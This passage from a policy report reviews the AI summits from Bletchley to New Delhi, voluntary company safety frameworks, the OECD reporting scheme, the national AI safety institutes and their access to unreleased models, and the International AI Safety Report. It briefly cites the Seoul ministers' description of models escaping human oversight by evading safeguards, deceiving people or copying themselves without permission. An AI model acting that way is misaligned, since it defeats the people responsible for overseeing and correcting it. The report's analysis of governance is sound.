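| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD, a UN fund for agriculture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Further cooperation, in general terms | No oversight body; voluntary platforms for sharing tools and practices |

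### Bletchley and Seoul

Governments at Bletchley focused mainly on frontier AI, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm. They feared deliberate misuse and loss of control over systems that do not follow human intent. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

Suleyman and colleagues had published their full proposal for an international panel only five days earlier, but the declaration contains nothing similar. The signatories resolved to support a network of scientific research on frontier safety and to make domestic policies that might differ by country. They referred four times to "existing international fora", which suggests they had little interest in creating a new one.

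Bletchley's more concrete results came from the host. In its account to Parliament, the British government listed a "State of the Science" report under Yoshua Bengio (the later International AI Safety Report), its new AI Safety Institute, and the safety policies it had encouraged leading companies to publish. Britain could have set up the institute and pressed the companies without a declaration. The declaration may have helped the report, since 28 governments had just agreed they wanted a shared understanding of the evidence.

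Six months later, in Seoul, only ten countries signed the leaders' declaration: the United States and nine of its allies or close partners. They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", so the agenda was already widening. They also called for AI that would "protect and promote democratic values". That phrase may have kept China away, though China did not sign the next day's ministers' statement either, which has no such phrase. Like China, Brazil and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign the ministers' statement, while Mexico and New Zealand signed for the first time.

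The ministers' statement describes severe risk in more detail than any other summit text. The Bletchley Declaration referred to "catastrophic harm" in general terms, while the ministers described two capabilities that could make a model a severe risk. One is meaningfully helping a non-state group to develop or obtain chemical or biological weapons. The other is escaping human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers also accepted that governments have a growing role in promoting outside evaluation of such models.

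The 27 governments then planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless mitigated. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. This work would have been useful to the advocates of an inspectorate, who had never said where their threshold lay. The signatories of the Paris statement commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there, but the statement contains no thresholds. Officials may have drafted proposals privately, but the summit passed without any mention of the deadline the governments had set.

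### The Paris statement

France and India co-hosted the next summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its declaration was the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all member states' delegations had voted by the evening of 6 February to endorse it as a non-binding instrument.

The signatories agreed on six priorities. They wanted wider access to AI, to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They also wanted innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability, and better coordination of international governance. Some signatories had launched an incubator for public-interest AI projects. The full group welcomed an observatory on AI's energy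 use, run with the International Energy Agency, and called for a network of observatories on jobs.

The Paris statement was the first summit text to leave out severe risk. It mentions safety mostly as one adjective or topic among several, and the only risk it names is to "information integrity". Yet it did more than the Bletchley Declaration for one of the 2023 proposals, because it was the only summit text whose signatories backed a standing scientific body by name. They reaffirmed their commitment to start an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, both of which came from the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement.

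Press counts of the signatories vary. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gave 60 countries, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64 signatories. The Canadian copy of the list has 58 countries, including the Vatican, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Late signatures may explain part of the difference, because the Élysée said more countries could sign in the hours after the event (Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, Reuters).

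Six of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley are not on the list of Paris signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. A country's absence does not prove that it refused to sign, but *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, says that several Bletchley participants besides the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

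### Vance's speech and the British reasons

J. D. Vance, the American vice president, addressed the summit before the refusals became public. According to the BBC, he warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and wanted "pro-growth AI policies" to come before safety. He also promised that nobody would turn American AI into a tool for authoritarian censorship. He told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety, according to the RUSI commentary. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, answered at the summit that AI needed rules to move forward.

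Vance attacked regulation in general, and the United States never said what it objected to in the statement. The Law Gazette reported that the country declined to give its reasons.

The British government gave reasons close to the opposite of Vance's. A spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions of national security. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* reports a different objection from a Downing Street spokesman, that the text did not reflect British policy on opportunity and security. The minister for AI told reporters that there were areas "we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*).

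Ministers and officials also denied that they were following Washington. "This isn't about the US", the Downing Street spokesman said. When asked, the prime minister's spokesperson was "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. The minister Alex Norris repeated the denial the next morning, according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* (2025).

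Members of Parliament spent months trying to find out more. On 12 February one of them asked whether the government would suggest any amendments to the declaration. Lord Vallance, a minister in the technology department, replied on 26 February, repeating the points about governance and national security and suggesting no amendments (Vallance, 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence*). His colleague Feryal Clark was slightly more forthcoming in a written answer of 7 March (Clark, 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence*). Clark wrote that Britain had "worked hard" to agree a text that balanced opportunity with security, but had not been able to reach agreement on every part. Britain had still signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effect on the workforce.

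On 29 April, Baroness Kramer asked Vallance which words the government had wanted removed, and he offered to write to her with "the precise details" (official record, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025). In July another minister, Baroness Twycross, wrote to a different peer who had raised the matter and again gave governance and national security as the reasons, in almost the same wording as in February (Twycross, 2025). None of these four answers identifies a passage that Britain wanted changed.

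The refusal drew criticism from people who had approved of Bletchley. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact told the BBC that the government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe and ethical AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology policy, found it hard to tell what in the declaration the government disagreed with. In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones asked whether Britain was going backwards, having hosted Bletchley and signed at Seoul. Vallance replied that it was "most certainly not" and pointed to the work of the British testing body, by then renamed the AI Security Institute.

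The trade body UKAI, however, cautiously welcomed the refusal to sign, because it worried about the energy the industry would need and because not signing kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

### Three explanations of the refusal

One explanation is that the two governments disliked particular words, which is probably true of the United States. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) relayed reports that Washington had raised concerns about the wording, which included "sustainable and inclusive AI". The RUSI commentary cites a report in The Times that the Americans had stipulated that there be no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final statement does not mention existential risk, but it includes environmental sustainability among its six priorities and refers to the UN repeatedly.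 If The Times was right, the United States refused to sign because only one of its three conditions was met. These reports are second-hand, and the American government has not confirmed them.

Objections to the environmental and inclusivity language are a weaker explanation for Britain's refusal to sign. Britain signed the separate sustainability agreement at the same summit, and Downing Street never complained about inclusivity.

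Britain officially said it had refused to sign because the statement contained too little on security. The Law Gazette accepted this explanation and concluded that the two countries had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". The explanation has some merit. The statement does not mention national security or the weapons risks that ministers had described in Seoul nine months earlier, and the RUSI commentary calls the draft that leaked during the summit vague and "bereft of firm commitments". Clark's answer also suggests that British negotiators had asked for changes. But if the government wanted stronger language on security, it could have published that language or at least told Parliament what it was.

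The third explanation is that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington. Figueiredo and Hersey reported speculation about this on the day. The BBC noted that President Trump had just decided on steel tariffs that would hit Britain, and that London was not expected to retaliate immediately. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that the refusal might be more about sending signals to the market and trade partners than about a major policy change.

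The signature lists fit this explanation but cannot confirm it. Britain, Israel, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia have the same record as the United States. All five signed at Bletchley, signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, are missing from the Paris list, and endorsed the New Delhi text. But Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which are also American allies, all signed in Paris.

Britain and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi text, which has no section on global governance and does not mention national security. By the reasons Britain gave for refusing to sign in Paris, it should have refused this text too. Its complaint about security was probably sincere, but does not seem to have decided the matter. The most obvious difference between the two summits was American endorsement.

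### New Delhi, where almost everyone signed

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft that officials circulated in Brussels on 10 February 2026, more than a week before the summit adopted its text. The final version differs only in small corrections, but it came out late. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that people had expected the declaration on Friday and that it appeared late on Saturday. Since the wording had hardly changed, the delay was probably about who would endorse it.

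Fortune counted 88 countries and international organisations at that point. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as posted on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 89. The current list from India's Ministry of External Affairs has 92, with Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala among the additions.

China is on every version of the list of countries that endorsed the New Delhi text, although few Chinese delegates seem to have come to the summit. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes a participant who described Chinese participation as "almost nonexistent" and notes that the summit overlapped with the Chinese New Year. Of the 58 countries that signed in Paris, 51 also endorsed the New Delhi text. The seven that did not include Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand.

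The New Delhi text omits much of what was in the Paris statement. It does not contain the words "inclusive", "sustainable", "ethical", "environment", "human rights" or "United Nations", and it does not mention the UN's scientific panel or AI dialogue. It addresses energy only in terms of efficiency. The signatories agreed to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty", and the section on security endorses "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that "enable innovation".

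The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. The signatories mostly did not adopt even the voluntary schemes attached to the summit. They "take note" of a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses and a network of scientific institutions. In diplomatic language, taking note of a document means acknowledging that it exists without approving it.

The New Delhi declaration left out most of the wording to which the United States had reportedly objected in Paris, and the United States signed it. India may not have dropped that wording to win US support. As host, it had its own interests, chiefly access to AI for poorer countries, and it may simply have written a different declaration. The United States did not change its position on the Paris statement. Instead, the other governments, including China's and France's, accepted a text without the parts that had divided them.

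The number of signatories doesn't mean much either. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration, as did Iran, Israel and the United States. Governments in open conflict will sign the same text when it imposes no obligations. Most commentators also saw the declaration as undemanding. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, described a global shift towards voluntary safety measures and faster innovation. Fortune found the week "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment, and reported mixed feelings among people who had hoped that countries other than the two AI superpowers would gain a say.

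The nuclear precedent supports a more charitable view of the New Delhi summit. Most countries have no company at the frontier of AI and have more reason to care about access to the technology than about thresholds for dangerous models. A summit about access could be the start of a bargain like the one behind the IAEA, in which countries accepted inspection in return for help. But the New Delhi text does not oblige anyone to provide access to AI or to accept checks in exchange.

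### From safety to action to impact, and on to Geneva

The summits' names changed with their agendas. Britain's meeting was the AI Safety Summit, and Seoul's was the AI Seoul Summit. According to the RUSI commentary, France rebranded the series as the AI Action Summit and expanded it to cover innovation and economic opportunity. India's was the AI Impact Summit, which had seven "chakras", or pillars, including one on trustworthy AI.

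The Paris summit's programme had changed as much as its name. Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary describes companies presenting their safety frameworks in hotels around the city, at events participants had hastily organised, while discussion of the new International AI Safety Report took place in a back room of the summit itself. Speakers at the opening told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen followed with a €200 billion investment fund. The New Delhi summit continued in this direction and attracted hundreds of thousands of participants. Sam Altman, who had asked for an inspectorate in 2023, was among the executives who attended.

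Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, writing from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, welcomed the Paris declaration's shift away from the "AI safety" framing, but thought the summit had wasted a chance to agree on regulation. People who worry mainly about jobs, discrimination or the concentration of wealth had found Bletchley narrow, and the Paris statement covered some of their concerns. They seem to have gained less from New Delhi, where human rights and market concentration both dropped out.

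The RUSI commentary advised against steering the Indian summit back to Bletchley's goals, arguing that a meeting about everything would produce watered-down texts. It recommended handling safety and security in separate channels with technical experts and the countries that lead in AI, and argued that American support should be easier to win for a narrow agenda on the most advanced models than for broad regulation. The New Delhi result partly bears this out, since a broad agenda did produce a watered-down text. The United States signed narrow language on severe risk at Bletchley and Seoul under President Biden, but the summits have not tested whether the Trump administration would do the same, because none has offered it such language.

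The next summit is planned for Geneva in June 2027. Governments ended the Bletchley and Seoul declarations by looking forward to the next meeting. The Paris signatories listed several upcoming events but not India's summit, and the New Delhi text does not mention Geneva, so the Swiss hosts have no agenda from an earlier declaration.

Switzerland has signed at every summit, including the ministers' statement in Seoul with its passages on weapons and loss of control. Britain still treats the summits as useful. On 23 June 2026 a minister named them first among the forums for cooperation on AI, ahead of the G7 and the United Nations, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Geneva summit can build on the wide membership of the New Delhi list, which has 90 countries. If its text returned to severe risk, fewer countries would probably sign, as happened in Seoul. China's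 signature would be as worth watching as that of the United States, because China has not signed a summit text on that subject since November 2023.

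## What was done after the promises

Companies and governments have made three voluntary arrangements since 2023 that resemble oversight. Companies signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit, the G7 countries wrote a code of conduct with a reporting scheme, and several governments formed a network of their AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. None of the three does the full work of an international inspector, who examines a foreign developer's systems or records and reports whether it has kept the rules. The institutes come closest because they test the models themselves, but they can do so only while the company and its home government allow it.

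A company's actions are better evidence of its commitment than its signature, because publishing a detailed policy or handing over an unreleased model requires it to give something up. But outsiders mostly see what companies choose to publish, so they know much more about which documents exist than about what happens inside the companies.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, names the first sixteen signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI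 of China. On 7 February 2025, officials added Magic, NVIDIA and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax to the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. In it, the company had to set the thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and describe what it would do if it could not. In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". No government promised as much at any of the summits. The ministers in Seoul only planned to work on thresholds.

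The Commitments don't provide for an outside check. Companies are to take advice on thresholds, "as appropriate", from the government of the country where they have their headquarters, and may share with it details too sensitive to publish. They must explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in judging their models and their compliance, so a company could keep this promise by explaining that no outsider does. Companies may change their approach if they publish their reasons.

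### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

The deadline fell on 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a simpler count of which signatories have published a framework at all. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven of the twenty, including xAI, whose framework was still a draft. Ten of the eleven were among the original sixteen signatories. Within a few weeks of that list, another tracker found that ten of the same sixteen had fallen short. Meta and xAI were in both groups.

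By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks for severe risks, and NVIDIA was the only addition in nine months. Six signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks, which is why *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight signatories failed to publish one, while other trackers name six. The Commitments apply only to frontier models, so a signatory that doesn't build any might think it has nothing to write about, but it did promise to publish.

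METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) also compares the contents of the twelve frameworks. The table sets some of its results against all twenty signatories.

| What the framework contains | Signatories that had it, December 2025 (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Any published framework for severe risks | 12 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
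| All of the above | 6 |

The six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The count may be slightly too strict, since the Commitments also accept thresholds based on something other than capability, such as estimates of risk.

### What the frameworks are worth

SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, has done the most detailed study of whether the frameworks would constrain anyone. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers scored them first, and two more checked the scores for consistency. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

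Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and low scores on it are unsurprising in a young industry. But they calculated that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by adopting the industry's best existing practice on every criterion.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to accept. This is the most important finding for inspection, because the frameworks often rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Inspectors could not check a company against such words in the way the IAEA checks declared uranium. Many frameworks also say only that the company "may consider" a major step such as pausing development. Google's early framework made its adoption of some measures depend on whether other developers did the same, and Meta's framework promised security as far as it was "commercially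 practicable".

Stelling and colleagues point out that the scores cover only what companies wrote. What companies do can be very different, as in xAI's case. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Its draft framework had also set specific thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on tests of cyber capability. The final version, published a month after the model, left those thresholds out. METR still counts xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds because of a passage about thresholds that xAI "may utilize".

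The trackers also disagree about which companies are doing well. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI ranked G42 third after helping it write its framework, as the paper discloses. These differences make the exact marks unreliable, though none of the trackers rates the companies highly.

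*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes using outside reviewers, but vague wording is also a problem for them. Reviewers who grade a framework as written would have to interpret much of it themselves. The paper's alternative is to translate each commitment into specific controls before the review, as auditors do in finance. That would make compliance easier to measure, but the company, or a firm it hires, would choose the controls.

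Some of the promises have weakened since Seoul. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published new grades for nine companies. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These are four of the six companies with a complete set of safeguards in METR's count. The institute did not grade the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

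The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades safety frameworks separately. Anthropic's B- was again the best result, while Mistral and DeepSeek failed. Seven outside reviewers gave the grades, mostly from public documents. Several are well-known advocates of stronger action on AI risk, so they may be strict. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights for others to inspect and adapt. That may explain a low overall grade, but it does not explain why Mistral had still published no framework in December 2025, about nineteen months after promising one.

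The weakening may not break the Commitments, which let companies revise their approach if they explain why. But a promise to pause does little to constrain a company that can cancel it on reaching the threshold.

Legislators have made parts of this system compulsory. California requires large developers to publish frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. This gives an official body a reason to read the safety plans of companies based outside the EU, which the Seoul Commitments did not do.

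### The G7 code and who reports under it

The G7 countries agreed the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, under Japan's presidency. They then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, to find a way to monitor whether organisations were adopting it. According to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD launched a standard questionnaire on 7 February 2025 in which organisations describe how their practices compare with the code.

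Nineteen organisations had reported by April 2025, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed 20 submissions for the OECD, which now gives the first-round total as 25. The counts probably differ because organisations can submit at any time. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that reported, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), so the scheme reached most of the best-known American developers.

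In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version to attract smaller organisations. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list published by the OECD (2026) also includes the retailer Zalando, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. It is a poor guide to frontier AI because it omits four of the leading developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The four companies could still file reports, and Anthropic and Google did so in the first round.

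Nobody checks the answers that organisations submit to the Hiroshima AI reporting framework. Organisations attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge and must report again every year, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD lists participants on its website but says that listing is not an endorsement or certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. In 2023, Ho and colleagues placed this kind of self-reporting at the least intrusive end of their scale.

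The scheme has some use because companies answer the same questions, so readers can compare the answers. A company that lied in a signed report would also risk embarrassment if an employee or a journalist exposed the lie, but the OECD could not discover it on its own.

### The institutes and their network

The United Kingdom and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023. The leaders' declaration at Seoul called for a network of such bodies, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

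The members began by testing models together. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered safeguards in languages other than English and the behaviour of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. This work is useful preparation for an inspectorate, which would need methods that give the same results in different countries. But anyone could download Llama, so the testers did not need Meta's permission, and they were not checking whether Meta had kept a promise.

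The two leading institutes soon took on different jobs. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias and free speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still had to evaluate national security risks, but it now also had to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The new duty is awkward for a member of a network meant to bring national approaches together. By the end of 2025 the network had also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

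Much of the technical work continued under the new names, since the risks in the ministers' statement at Seoul were already largely security risks. The larger limitation is that institutes have gained access to unreleased models through separate deals with individual companies. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reported that the two companies signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024 that provided for access to new models before and after release. South Korea's institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI in June 2026, making South Korea the fourth country to do so, after the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, according to IANS's *S. Korea Forges AI Security Alliance with OpenAI* (2026).

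The institutes have sometimes shared their findings. Before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the British institute tested the model and passed its results to its American counterpart. This is the clearest example of cross-border inspection in any of the three arrangements, but the testers had no agreed international rule to apply and no power to delay the release.

### Britain's access to American models

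Four developers agreed at the time of the Bletchley summit to let the British institute test models before release. By late April 2024 three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The institute nevertheless built working relationships with the companies, and by 2026 it was routinely testing leading models before release.

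On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw the models from all users. The government lifted the ban after a few weeks but let only selected American organisations use Mythos 5, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

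On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to Britain's AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

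Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior official said that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

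The American position was defensible. Models that can break into computer systems are a security risk, and a government might well want to protect its own networks before even a friendly foreign agency handles such models. The White House also asked only for a delay, but a few weeks can defeat the purpose of testing before release.

The British government could do little except persuade. Its officials played down the effect of the request and stressed how closely the two countries worked together. Prime Minister Andy Burnham was in New York that week to propose a leading role for AISI in AI safety, while President Trump called worldwide regulation of AI a "globalist scheme".

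The administration then reversed itself, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to requests for comment when Reuters relayed the report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would be able to test leading models before release. He gave some of the credit to a recent meeting of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

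Access without a treaty therefore depended on the companies' goodwill, the American government's permission and British lobbying. A request from the White House was apparently enough to interrupt it, without a new law. Britain had no agreement to cite in protest and no international board to complain to. A treaty would not have guaranteed access, as the Iranian case shows, but inspectors shut out under a treaty can report it to a board and to other governments. AISI's exclusion became public only through a letter to a parliamentary committee and leaks to the press.

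The dispute also shows that the institutes are worth having. The US government would hardly have controlled access to AISI's tests if they were a formality, and Narayan would not have lobbied to get it back. AISI is the best-funded government body of its kind, but it still lost access. An institute in a smaller country, with less expertise to offer the companies, would probably have found access harder to regain.

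### More pledges in 2026

Companies have continued to make promises. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, some adopted voluntary commitments to publish statistics on how people use AI and to improve its performance across languages (Mint, *AI Summit*, 2026). In September, six companies signed a White House commitment that includes independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Auditors could do much of what an inspector does, but this scheme is American and relies on self-regulation, so it gives other governments no right to see the results.

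The meeting with the King also led companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI to agree in December to the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development named after the Scottish house where he had invited them to meet. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with British-American relations, drafted the principles.

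## The International AI Safety Report

Besides testing models, Britain's AI Security Institute supplies most of the staff who run the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), in which a team of scientists reviews the published evidence on advanced AI for governments. Of the early responses to calls for a panel like the IPCC, the Safety Report came closest. Its interim version appeared in May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit. The team works much faster than the IPCC, mainly because its chair, Yoshua Bengio, decides the final wording and governments only advise him. This arrangement also gives governments little stake in the result. The United States named an adviser for the interim report and for the first full report of January 2025, but did not back the second report, of February 2026.

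### Who writes it and who has the last word

The report's mandate dates from 2 November 2023, the day after the Bletchley Declaration. Britain, as chair of the summit, announced in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) that the countries present had agreed to support a report on frontier AI. It had commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to lead the work. He was to summarise existing research without making recommendations, and Britain would provide the secretariat. The other governments signed nothing, and agreeing to "support" the report did not oblige them to pay for it, use it or stay involved.

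The plan was similar to the panel that Schmidt and Suleyman had proposed two weeks earlier, but less ambitious. Bengio's team reviews research on capabilities and risks, and relies on tests run by others. Its mandate doesn't include tracking who is deploying which models.

The rules came in February 2024, and the UK government said IPCC practice had partly inspired them. Like the IPCC's rules on evidence, they require writers to cite high-quality sources, acknowledge where experts disagree and stay neutral on policy. The two bodies differ much more in who makes the decisions. The table compares them, using the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) for the rules and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) for how the team now reviews its drafts.

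| Step | Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the scope | The chair decides, with advice from a panel that governments name | Member governments agree on it |
| Choosing the writers | The chair appoints them | Elected scientists choose them, mostly from government nominees |
| Reviewing drafts | Outside specialists comment first, then the advisory panel, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups; writers use the comments "where appropriate" | Experts and governments comment in rounds; authors must consider every comment, and the IPCC publishes the replies |
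| Settling the final text | The chair decides | Governments approve the summary line by line |
| Handling dissent | Panel members may put their view in a footnote or appendix | Governments may have disagreement recorded or a sentence deleted |

Each country at Bletchley could name one member of the Expert Advisory Panel, and so could the UN. The European Union (EU) and the OECD also have seats. Some members are academics, such as China's Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and others are officials. Under the 2024 rules, the panel meets at least twice for each report. If its members cannot agree, the chair decides.

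Government nominees commented on drafts of the first full report, as did Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. According to the UK government, the writers included feedback where needed. The government's claim on the same page that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" is therefore too strong, although the rules ensured that no government or company could insist on a change.

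Bengio's authority saves a lot of time. The IPCC took two years to produce its first assessment, and his team took six months to produce its interim report. The 2026 report came out on 3 February and covers evidence published before December 2025. Writing on the first full report ended on 5 December 2024, but before publication OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had done much better than any earlier model on tests of programming and of abstract and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a two-page note under his own name, admitting that until recently he had thought one of the results out of reach and asking readers to bear in mind that AI had advanced since his colleagues assessed the risks. An IPCC chair could hardly do this, because governments would already have approved the text.

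No government has approved any of the Safety Report's text, so governments can disown it more easily than an IPCC summary. Each edition includes a disclaimer that it may not represent the views of the governments that supported it.

This loss may be smaller than it looks, because the United States distanced itself from an IPCC report in 2018 even after approving it. Line-by-line approval would also have let every government, including the one that was about to leave, delay or dilute the 2026 report. The New Delhi summit declaration, adopted later that month, does not contain the word "risk", which gives some idea of what governments could have agreed on.

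The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes a compromise for the later UN body, in which an advisory council would approve the final report by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. The council could also amend the wording by the same majority. The Initiative intended this to encourage political support. No single government could block a report under this rule, but a large enough group could rewrite a scientific finding, which governments at the IPCC can rarely do when the report's authors object.

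### Three reports and two updates

The lengths of the two full reports in the table come from Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key* and BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The second report has 1,451 references, according to BISI.

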